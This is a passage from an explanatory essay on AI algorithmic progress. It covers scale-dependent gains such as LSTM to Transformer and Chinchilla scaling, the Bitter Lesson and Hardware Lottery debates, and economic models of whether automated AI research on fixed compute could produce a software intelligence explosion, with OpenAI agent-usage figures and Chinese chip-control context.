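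### From LSTMs to Transformers

The main evidence that this happens in practice comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT. They wanted to explain the 22,000-fold gain from better algorithms that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. In a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one modern component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss.

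The gains were small. The largest, 1.87-fold, came from rescaling the numbers inside the network before each stage of processing instead of after it. A better optimizer gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a newer way of representing word order gave 1.44-fold. None of the other changes reached 1.2-fold.

The gains were smaller still in combination. Before the Transformer, the standard network for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, whereas a Transformer can access every earlier token directly. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, gives a total of 21.7-fold. When the team compared a complete modern Transformer with an LSTM at the same loss, the gain was only 7.9-fold. They suggest an analogy with putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a real Model T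 because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the experiment would exaggerate how much better engines contributed to the car's progress.

Adding published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raised the total for small models to only about 76-fold, which left a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

Most of it appeared when the team varied the amount of compute. They trained Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, and fitted a scaling law to each group. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. The difference looks slight, but

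1 − 0.067/0.093 ≈ 0.28

so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 1.9. The advantage grew from 7.9-fold at the higher of two target losses to 29-fold at the lower one. By the fitted curves, an LSTM needs about 100 times as much compute for the lower loss as for the higher, and 100^0.28 is 3.6, close to the observed growth.

Improvements made to the Transformer after 2017 did not become more useful as computing power grew. The team built a "retro" version without four of them, and its exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's. AdamW, the optimizer in the modern version, also had about the same exponent as an older one. So most of these changes helped a little at every scale, while the benefit of replacing the LSTM grew with scale.

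The team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its figure for a notable model's training compute in 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better division of compute between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes with the same gain at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes supply 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The total gain is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate, and it has halved as the team revised its work. The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* put the total for the same period at 6,930-fold. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the study, attributed 91 percent of the gain to the two changes in its summary of the first version, which extended the curves to 2025. Because the share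 has hardly changed, it is a safer figure to use than the total.

### The split between model size and data

The smaller of the two scale-dependent gains came from replacing OpenAI's 2020 Kaplan scaling law with DeepMind's Chinchilla rule, under which model size and training data grow in roughly equal proportion.

In the units used by Gundlach's team, Kaplan's rule for the number of parameters *N* and tokens *D* is

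*N* = 3.6 × 10^(−6) · *C*^0.73 and *D* = 4.6 × 10^4 · *C*^0.27

For 10^23 FLOP of training compute, the formula in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" gives a model with about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla formula gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens.

To compare the results, the team took the Chinchilla paper's formula for the loss as correct:

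*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

The second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third is the error from having too little data. Under Kaplan's rule at 10^23 FLOP, these terms are 0.06 and 0.37. Most of their total comes from the shortage of data, and the model is already so large that enlarging it further would hardly help. Under the Chinchilla rule, the terms are 0.14 and 0.17, which reduces their total from 0.43 to 0.31.

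The loss formula gives a gain from the correction of almost nothing at 10^19 FLOP, 1.8-fold at 10^21 and 7.3-fold at 10^23. The reason is that Kaplan's rule adds data so slowly. The error from too little data falls only as *C*^(−0.27 × 0.28), or about *C*^(−0.076), while under the better rule the whole removable error falls as about *C*^(−0.154). For very large budgets the gain therefore grows as

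*C*^(1 − 0.076/0.154) ≈ *C*^0.51

which is about the square root of compute, and faster than the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

Later researchers traced the error in Kaplan's law mainly to experimenting on models that were too small and leaving some parameters out of the count. The calculation of the 3.7-fold gain assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022 and Chinchilla's afterwards. Gundlach and his co-authors don't know how many did, so the figure compares the two rules and may not match the gain developers actually made.

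### Why growth in compute can look like better software

If the gain from a method grows with compute, the measured rate of software progress depends on the older method used as a baseline. Gundlach's team imagines a series of modern Transformers with mixtures of experts, each trained with more compute than the last. Their software efficiency rises by about 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs. The team assumes that a mixture of experts gives a twofold gain over an ordinary Transformer at any scale, so the rate of progress is zero when ordinary Transformers are the baseline.

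Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The LSTM comparison shows how much compute we would need today if nobody had invented the Transformer. The second comparison is the relevant one for a company deciding what to do next, because it already has the Transformer.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes describes a world in which developers adopt the Transformer in 2018 and then only add compute, never improving their algorithms. By 2025, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM has grown tenfold. A study that measures software efficiency against the LSTM would report a further tenfold improvement over those seven years, or about 39 percent a year, even though the algorithms had not changed. With the invented exponents of 0.06 and 0.08, a company that increased its compute fivefold a year would appear to improve its software by 71 percent a year.

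Statistical studies of released models can make the same mistake. The equation in the Rosetta Stone paper, for instance, relies on the constant-factor assumption. If newer methods gain more than older ones from each tenfold increase in compute, large recent models will score higher than the equation predicts from their compute. Because these models are also the latest, the surplus will appear in the fit as an effect of date, and so of better software.

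The size of the effect depends on whether the compute budget grows or stays fixed. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, uses the first version of the MIT figures, in which efficiency grew 21,400-fold along the path of rising compute but only 155-fold for a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Nearly all of the slower growth came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

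One can imagine an even stronger dependence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts the usual assumption, that capability is algorithm quality *A* times training compute *T*, with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*

If algorithm quality *A* is 100 and compute *T* is 10, capability is 100. Doubling *A* adds nothing because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling *T* raises capability to 400. Nobody believes that language models follow this formula exactly, but it shows how many good ideas could go unused until there was enough compute. A study that divided capability by compute would then record a burst of software progress as soon as compute increased.

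### How far the evidence reaches

The experiments were very small. The final runs took three days on eight V100s, a GPU already several generations old, and the largest LSTM used about 10^17 FLOP. The headline totals are for 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 100,000 times more. Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, called this "heroically extrapolating" and added that the dependence on scale might change at larger scales. The 29-fold figure also seems to involve some extrapolation, since the fitted curve implies that an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach that loss, more than the team used to train its largest one.

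The team tested how much the total gain depends on the exponents. If the difference between them were 25 percent smaller or larger than measured, with the curves still passing through the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the gain would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in every variant, but the agreement between 3,360 and the older estimate of 22,000 is weak evidence for either figure.

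The LSTM might have done better with more care. Researchers have spent years learning how to enlarge Transformers, but have published very little on enlarging LSTMs. Gundlach and his co-authors admit that thorough tuning at every size might reduce the gap or change the exponent. They also followed older practice by letting the LSTM learn from connections across only 32 tokens at a time, compared with 128 for the Transformer, and this may have held the LSTM back. They did test a two-layer LSTM, which performed worse than their one-layer version.

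The choice of changes also matters. In his later article on the NanoGPT speedrun, Gundlach concedes that the team tested changes that had proved historically important, and so were likely to work on large models. He distinguishes improvements that grow with scale from tricks that work only at one size, such as a special learning rate. A fair sample of everything researchers tried would contain many more of those tricks.

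The study did no experiments on data, either. It cited a comparison in which most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, and used that as a rough limit, but left data out of the main total. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested the effect of data directly by combining model designs from GPT-2 to the recent OLMo-2 with collections of text from 2019 to 2025. Better data mattered more than better designs. The designs all came after the Transformer, so the result does not contradict the MIT study, in which changes after 2017 also added little. It suggests that data could easily account for the missing factor of 6.5.

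The benefit of improving training data can grow or shrink as computing power increases. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited by Forethought, found that removing poor text helps when compute is scarce, but that filtering nothing works best when compute is plentiful. If so, some data improvements that look impressive in small tests would help the largest developers little.

### Mixtures of experts and reasoning

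The MIT study probably understates how many improvements depend on scale. The largest gain it assumes doesn't depend on scale is the twofold gain from mixtures of experts. It took that figure from the literature because such models are hard to test at small sizes. Later research on larger models has made it doubtful that the gain is independent of scale.

*Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fitted a scaling law for how many times as much compute an ordinary network needs as an equally good mixture of experts. This gain rises with compute, and it rises as the mixture uses a smaller fraction of its parameters for each token. For a mixture that uses 3.1 percent of its parameters for each token, the law predicts a gain of more than sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP. To check the law, the researchers fitted it only to networks with gains below sixfold, and it still predicted the larger gains well. In one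 full test, a model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active for each token, matched an ordinary model with 6.1 billion.

Forethought reports that an earlier paper on mixtures of experts estimated a 20-fold gain with only 10^20 FLOP. The two estimates disagree badly about the size of the gain, since the larger one applies to a hundredth of the compute, but both show it growing with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) provides weak evidence that the gain levels off. Going from one expert to sixteen raised the best number of training tokens per active parameter about 4.5-fold at 10^20 FLOP, but only threefold at 10^21. The evidence is weak because these figures describe the best design and do not measure efficiency.

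Replacing the twofold gain in the MIT total with a scale-dependent sevenfold gain raises the total to about 11,800 and the scale-dependent share from 88 to 97 percent. But the sevenfold gain comes from 2025 designs and the MIT total stops in 2023, so this substitution works better as a guide to recent models than as a correction to the history.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also argues that the most valuable methods in DeepSeek-V3, which used a mixture of experts, work best at large scale. The model's final training run took 2.8 million hours of GPU time, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 31 million on faster chips. DeepSeek's was still a very large run, and the company could not have gained as much from the same methods on a few dozen chips. Its success therefore doesn't prove, as people often claim, that clever programming can replace computing power.

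Training models to reason probably depends on scale as well, because a model has to succeed sometimes before there is anything to reinforce. If a model solves one problem in ten, the developer gets a success to reinforce about every ten attempts, but if it solves only one in 100,000, the developer will probably give up. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning began to work for language models partly because ordinary training had made them good enough to succeed often enough. Ho likewise suspects that reasoning training would have been wasted on GPT-2.

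Nobody has measured the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training at several scales. This would be hard to do because reasoning training comes last, so its effect depends on every earlier choice about data and training. Forethought thinks the gain probably depends strongly on scale but admits that the evidence is only suggestive.

### The Bitter Lesson

The reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the main lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin", because computation keeps getting cheaper. In his account, researchers tend to work as if the amount of computation were fixed, in which case building human knowledge into a program is one of the few ways to improve it. But within a little more than the length of a typical project, much more computation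 becomes available, and the general method overtakes the hand-built one.

In the notation used above, human knowledge gives a program a small *a*, so it starts well, and a general learning method has a larger α′. The method with the larger exponent wins if compute grows enough, whatever the starting gap. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM fits this pattern, except that both are general learning methods and neither relies much on knowledge of grammar. No one in 2017 could have used Sutton's lesson to choose between the two, and someone had to train both at several sizes to find out which was better.

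Sutton also doesn't say how long one has to wait. "Ultimately" could mean two years or fifty, and a hand-built program may be useful for all of that time. He gives the falling cost of calculation as the "ultimate reason" for his lesson, but most of the growth in compute for language models came from higher spending. His argument works just as well when the extra compute comes from a bigger budget.

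### The Hardware Lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (2020), by Sara Hooker, then at Google, offers a rival explanation for why some ideas succeed. Hooker says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. An idea that doesn't suit them can look like a failure for decades. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but could not get parts made precisely enough to build it. Others rediscovered several of his ideas a century later, when electronics made them practical.

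Sutton and Hooker both argue that hardware strongly influences which AI ideas succeed. Sutton focuses on how much computation researchers have available, while Hooker focuses on which kinds of computation the hardware does well. In Hooker's view, an idea may succeed through luck, and a better one may go unused.

#### Neural networks in 2012

Backpropagation is the best test of both arguments. It calculates how much each of a network's parameters contributed to an error, so that the computer can adjust them all, and nearly all neural networks learn this way. Hooker says it was invented in 1963 and reinvented in 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image, appeared in 1982, and researchers combined them with backpropagation in 1989. But most of the field accepted deep networks, which have many layers, only after AlexNet, a convolutional network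 trained on GPUs, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012.

On Sutton's account, networks that learned their own visual features could not beat programs that used features designed by human experts until 2012, because computing was too expensive to make the networks large enough. If the price of computing halved every two years, it fell by a factor of nearly 3,000 between 1989 and 2012.

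Hooker attributes the slow progress of neural networks to the type of processor available. A conventional processor handles instructions largely in sequence and moves data through a narrow channel to memory, which makes it slow at the matrix multiplication in neural networks. Researchers had pointed out the need for massively parallel machines by the early 1980s. Several groups later built special chips for neural networks, but there were too few buyers to pay for new generations of them. Parallel machines such as the Connection Machine of 1985 were mostly suited to the logic programming that dominated AI at the time. Researchers eventually got the parallel hardware they needed from GPUs, whose development had been funded by sales to gamers.

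Hooker's most striking evidence is a pair of experiments. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 conventional processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two conventional cores and four GPUs. The comparison shows how much the right kind of chip helped, but it also counts against the strongest form of her argument. Conventional processors could train a large network for anyone who could afford thousands of them, so the obstacle was the price of the calculation and not its type.

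Sutton is right about the direction of progress, because cheaper calculation of almost any kind would probably have made neural networks the leading method eventually. Hooker is right about the timing. Conventional processors had almost stopped getting faster by the 2010s, and without GPUs the wait would have been much longer. The timing depended on the price of the particular calculation that neural networks need, and that price depended on demand from gamers.

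Besides faster machines, AlexNet had more than a million labelled photographs to learn from, a collection that nobody had in 1989. It also used newer techniques such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to stop it from memorising the examples, so it doesn't follow that a program from 1989 would have won the contest on a 2012 GPU. Convolutional networks also rely on some human knowledge, because their design builds in the fact that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another corner of the picture. They needed much less such knowledge than their rivals, which is a weaker version of Sutton's claim and easier to defend.

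#### Did the best idea win?

Hooker's claim that luck favoured neural networks over something better is harder to test than the rest of her argument. Testing it would require knowing how the losing ideas would have done on machines designed for them, and she accepts that such evidence is scarce. Her main recent example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together. It runs reasonably well on conventional processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's TPUs, which are optimised for matrix multiplication. This explains why few people pursued capsule networks, but it isn't evidence that they would have worked better than the networks people used instead.

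The Transformer is a better test, because the MIT study's results separate the two explanations, although that was not the study's purpose. A Transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits a GPU, while an LSTM has to process them in order. Gundlach and colleagues counted operations rather than hours, and a GPU's advantage in parallel work does not affect the number of operations a network needs to reach a given loss. The 7.9-fold and 29-fold gains therefore came from learning more per operation, not from a better fit with the hardware. The Transformer's fit with GPUs was a further advantage, and may explain why companies were willing to make it so large.

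Luck also plays a smaller part once an idea has succeeded, because people then build machines for it. Google designed its TPUs after neural networks had proved themselves. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) makes this point against a one-sided reading of Hooker, and argues that researchers can influence hardware as well as adapt to it, by writing software for chips that are not yet widely available and so creating a market for them. But the favoured idea can then become hard to displace. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives the example of text diffusion, an alternative way of generating text that might prove better in the long run but lacks hardware that runs it as efficiently as current hardware runs Transformers.

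### Did growing compute select the methods?

This does not explain why the most successful methods have needed scale. The best methods may simply have that property. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests another reason, that researchers found such methods because compute was growing. A company that expects to have five times as much compute next year has good reason to look for methods that will use it well, and it can test them. If compute had stayed the same, researchers would have had little reason to look for the Transformer's successor among methods that need a thousand times more compute, and no way to test them. They might have looked harder for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories with small budgets still do.

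More compute also makes scale-dependent methods easier to notice. Forethought considers what would happen if someone tried the Transformer for the first time in 2026 and implemented it badly. It might be 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times better, but the improvement would still be obvious. On the smaller computers of an earlier period, the same implementation might have lost to a well-tuned LSTM, and its inventor might have given up.

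If growing compute guided which methods researchers looked for, we can learn little from the historical record about how fast software would have improved on fixed hardware. The MIT curves show how much less useful existing methods would be with less compute, but not what researchers would have invented instead. That uncertainty matters most for predictions about AI systems that do AI research with a fixed supply of chips.

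## Whether one factor could carry progress without the other

Whether AI systems could speed up AI research on a fixed supply of chips depends on how well programming can substitute for hardware. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which describes how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. The inputs here are research labour (the people or AI systems that design and program experiments) and the compute that runs those experiments.

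Suppose that researchers become 10 percent more expensive relative to compute. A company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will then use about 20 percent more compute per researcher if the elasticity is 2, but only about 5 percent more if it is 0.5. The standard formula for two inputs is

*F* = (γ · *K*^ρ + (1 − γ) · *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where *F* is research output, *K* is compute for experiments, *L* is research labour, γ is the weight of compute and σ is the elasticity. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ · *L*^(1 − γ).

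With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to

*F* = 2*KL* / (*K* + *L*)

If both inputs start at 1, output is also 1. Ten times the labour raises it to 1.8, and no amount of labour can raise it past 2, because the researchers have more ideas than they can test. With a higher elasticity, the same increase in labour has a very different effect:

| Research labour, with compute fixed | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
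|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

There is no ceiling when the elasticity σ is above 1. With σ = 2, the formula even implies that a laboratory could produce some research with no compute at all, which is unrealistic. An elasticity below 1 always imposes a ceiling, but it can be high. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 16 when σ is 0.8 and 512 when σ is 0.9. An elasticity slightly below 1 would therefore still allow a great deal of progress before compute ran short.

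### More hardware with the same methods

The formula is symmetric in its inputs, so with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited compute and the same staff would also only double research output. But developers can use extra compute for larger training runs as well as for experiments, and a larger run gives a better model even without new ideas.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* draws on estimates that imply a gain of about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index from each tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, fivefold yearly growth in compute would add about 10 points a year with no improvement in software. If budgets stopped growing and compute grew only because chips got cheaper, the gain would be about 2.5 points a year. The best score on the index has recently risen by 14 points a year.

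Together, a threefold yearly gain from software and the fivefold growth in compute would predict nearly 18 points a year, which is faster than the actual pace, so at least one of the rates is probably too high. Still, hardware alone could apparently sustain much of the recent pace as long as companies kept multiplying their budgets, which they can't do for many more years. After that, hardware would deliver less than a fifth of that pace.

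### Automated research on fixed hardware

The opposite case, in which programming improves while the supply of chips stays the same, has attracted far more debate. Companies can copy AI systems more quickly than they can add human programmers. If AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers, better software would let the same chips run more of these systems, which would then write even better software. The runaway version of this loop is known as a *software intelligence explosion*.

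*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, Forethought, 2025) examines this possibility. Davidson suggests that only a "double digits" number of top human researchers may be driving today's biggest innovations, according to the Transformer article *When AI starts writing itself*. A company with AI systems as good as those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies.

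A larger research force is not enough for an explosion, because ideas also get harder to find. Anson Ho explains for Epoch AI that the usual model represents this with the returns to software research, *r*. Doubling all the research effort ever spent makes software 2^*r* times as efficient, and the threshold for an explosion is *r* = 1. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to software efficiency. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling of total effort takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three months. If *r* is 0.5, the next takes about 17 months and the one after that two years, so progress keeps slowing and there is no explosion.

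Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Davidson and Eth pointed out that these rest on a threefold yearly gain in software efficiency, which they considered too low. One can see how much this matters from a simple formula in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in which *r* is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple each year,

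*r* = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

and if software efficiency grows tenfold instead, as Ho thinks it does,

*r* = ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1

This is a strong point in favour of an explosion, but Ho thinks the usual estimates also err in the other direction, because they credit research effort with the extra gains that scale-dependent methods owed to larger training runs. By Forethought's figures, software efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7 if compute had stayed fixed. Applying that ratio to *r* lowers it from 2.1 back to about 1.1. The calculation is rough, but the two corrections seem to nearly cancel out.

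Ho concludes that an explosion is less likely than he used to think. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year at about 15 percent. He also sees a way around the limit on training compute. If recent progress came mostly from better data, automated researchers might keep improving models by building better practice environments for them, without larger training runs.

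Past dependence on scale also does not prove that progress would be slow on fixed hardware. Forethought suggests that each level of compute may make new methods worth finding. If the world stopped adding chips when the largest runs reached 10^32 FLOP, automated researchers might find many methods that would be useless at 10^27. The history of software at smaller scales would then be a poor guide to how much they could achieve.

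### Compute for experiments

Researchers have to test a new method even if it needs no larger training run. Many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", as Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, put it in remarks that Ho quotes. If researchers can only tell which ideas work at large scale by running experiments near the size of a frontier model, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. But they might also design much better experiments and so need fewer.

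Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this by estimating the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company chooses the cheapest mix of inputs, then

ln(*K*/*L*) = σ · ln(*w*/*p*) + constant

where *w* is the wage of a researcher and *p* is the price of compute. The elasticity is the slope of the line, and their data gave 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies had responded by using a great deal more of it per employee, which suggests that one substitutes easily for the other.

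They then counted the number of near-frontier experiments that a company can afford, which may be the relevant input because a realistic test of a new method needs more compute as models grow. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. In this version the estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra labour would add nothing without more of these experiments.

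The requirements for an explosion depend on which version is used. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion only requires *r* to be above 1, as in Davidson and Eth's argument. If it is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling. For an explosion to occur then, past discoveries would have to make new ones so much easier that even a constant human staff would produce an explosion, a condition Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

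Neither estimate is reliable. The data consist of 27 yearly observations, in which the headcounts include salespeople and the wages are partly estimated from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu report similar results in every variation they tried, but when they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1 but too close to rule out 1. The same estimate was 1.49 with only the data since 2020, with a standard error of 0.67.

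The figures for research compute are the weakest part. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu also helped write, cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it may well have changed as the companies grew. The assumption weakens the second version most, because it fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so that version's close fit is weak evidence for it.

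Better evidence would have to come from experiments. The 2026 paper proposes that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so it suggests using AI agents in place of human staff, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Ho would also like to see how software progress changes when researchers are short of compute.

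### Dividing the work among many researchers

A company could have enough chips for every experiment and still be unable to use a million researchers. Most models of automated research assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right. No matter how many engineers join a robot factory, they will not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds.

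The same is true of AI research. Many steps in a training run have to wait for earlier steps, so extra chips allow more runs at once but do not shorten any one of them. Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. AI systems doing research may be better at this than people, because a new copy can start with everything the existing copies know. But copies of one model tend to share biases, so a hundred of them may explore fewer ideas than a hundred people would.

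Trammell therefore adds to the model the technology for dividing up research, such as tools that coordinate teams of agents. Progress is then limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology. If the technology improves as fast as the research force grows, the usual conclusions stand. If it improves more slowly, an explosion may still happen but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

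Nobody knows which of these is closest to the truth. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time, and finding the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work. His argument shows that a high elasticity of substitution would not guarantee an explosion, but until someone runs this test, it gives no estimate of the delay.

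### Chinese laboratories and chip controls

Chinese AI companies provide the closest thing to a real test of whether programming can make up for hardware, because US restrictions limit the chips they can buy. To a large extent, they have stayed close to the frontier anyway. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months and with less training compute.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that in July 2026, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 57 on a combined index of nine tests. The leading model, Claude Opus 5, scored 61, and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56. As of early December 2026, the best Chinese models remain some months behind the best American ones.

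General progress in software can explain part of this. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold a year, a developer who gets there four months later needs 1.4 times less compute. If it falls tenfold a year, the developer needs 2.2 times less. A follower also knows that the method works, which saves many failed experiments. This helps a company catch up, but doesn't help it reach a new level first.

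Distillation makes the test still harder to interpret, because it also draws on the compute behind the stronger model. *Claude Opus 5 outscores Fable 5 on 8 of 13 benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House accused a Chinese laboratory of covertly distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute doubted that this could fully explain the Chinese model's performance, because Fable 5 had been continuously available only since 1 July and the Chinese model was too strong to have come from simple distillation in that time. His argument about timing is persuasive for Fable 5, but it doesn't rule out distillation from earlier models. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the catching up distillation explains.

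The restrictions have also left a large gap, because Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

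If that forecast is right, Moonshot's programmers can't fully make up for the missing chips, but they can still make progress without them, at perhaps half the pace. The forecast is one company's expectation, reported second-hand, about a loss that has not yet happened. No laboratory exists that could provide a clean test, because it would need to have few chips, no access to stronger models and no knowledge of what others had done.

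### When compute buys programming

Labour and compute are becoming harder to separate because companies now use compute to do programming. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, 62 percent more than in September. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day. If these AI agents find a better training method, it will count as software progress, even though OpenAI used compute to find it.

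If AI did all the research, a company would have to divide its chips between running AI researchers and running their experiments. Doubling the number of chips would double both inputs, and therefore the output, whatever the elasticity. Better software would only let the same chips run more researchers. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5 and chips initially split equally, unlimited improvement of that kind would raise output at most fourfold, even if the company moved nearly all its chips to experiments. Hardware would then matter more to the pace of research than it does now.

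#### What OpenAI's figures measure

AI is still far from doing all the research. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of attempts to monitor training runs and 35 percent of attempts to launch them. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that they succeeded in 29 percent of attempts to build environments for training and testing models. The lowest figure was 25 percent, for writing the code that serves models to users.

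This unevenness limits the overall effect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research tasks as complements, so doing more of one task does little to make up for doing less of another. In the extreme case, if agents did half of a team's work instantly and people did the rest at the old speed, the team would finish at most twice as fast. Making the agents cheaper would not speed up the team further, because the agents would still be unable to do the other half.

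The success rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The figures understate progress if researchers delegate harder work as the models improve, and overstate it if they learn to avoid tasks on which agents fail.

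More research activity does not necessarily mean more progress. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had more compute by then. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only slightly faster than the 14 points Epoch AI finds. Research takes months to reach a finished model, so the recent surge in agent use may not have affected these scores yet. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks automation played only a lesser part in the company's acceleration in 2026.

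People also still supply most of the important ideas. Infobae reports that the researchers OpenAI interviewed about GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, attributed every core idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the key insights.

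OpenAI's staff survey allows a rough estimate of how much coding agents raise research output. It asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. If these losses would hurt a team equally, the formula for research output gives compute a weight of about 0.6 and puts the loss at about 20 percent of output. These results change little between elasticities of 0.5 and 2. To make up for such a loss, the agents must raise output by about a quarter.

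That is much less than the productivity gains people report for themselves, which range from 1.4-fold to about fourfold in the sources that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects. The calculation relies on answers to hypothetical questions, and a team with agents may miss its colleagues less. But it covers a team's whole output, including work that has to wait for compute, whereas a researcher who reports a fourfold gain may be thinking mainly of writing code.

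#### How strong the loop is

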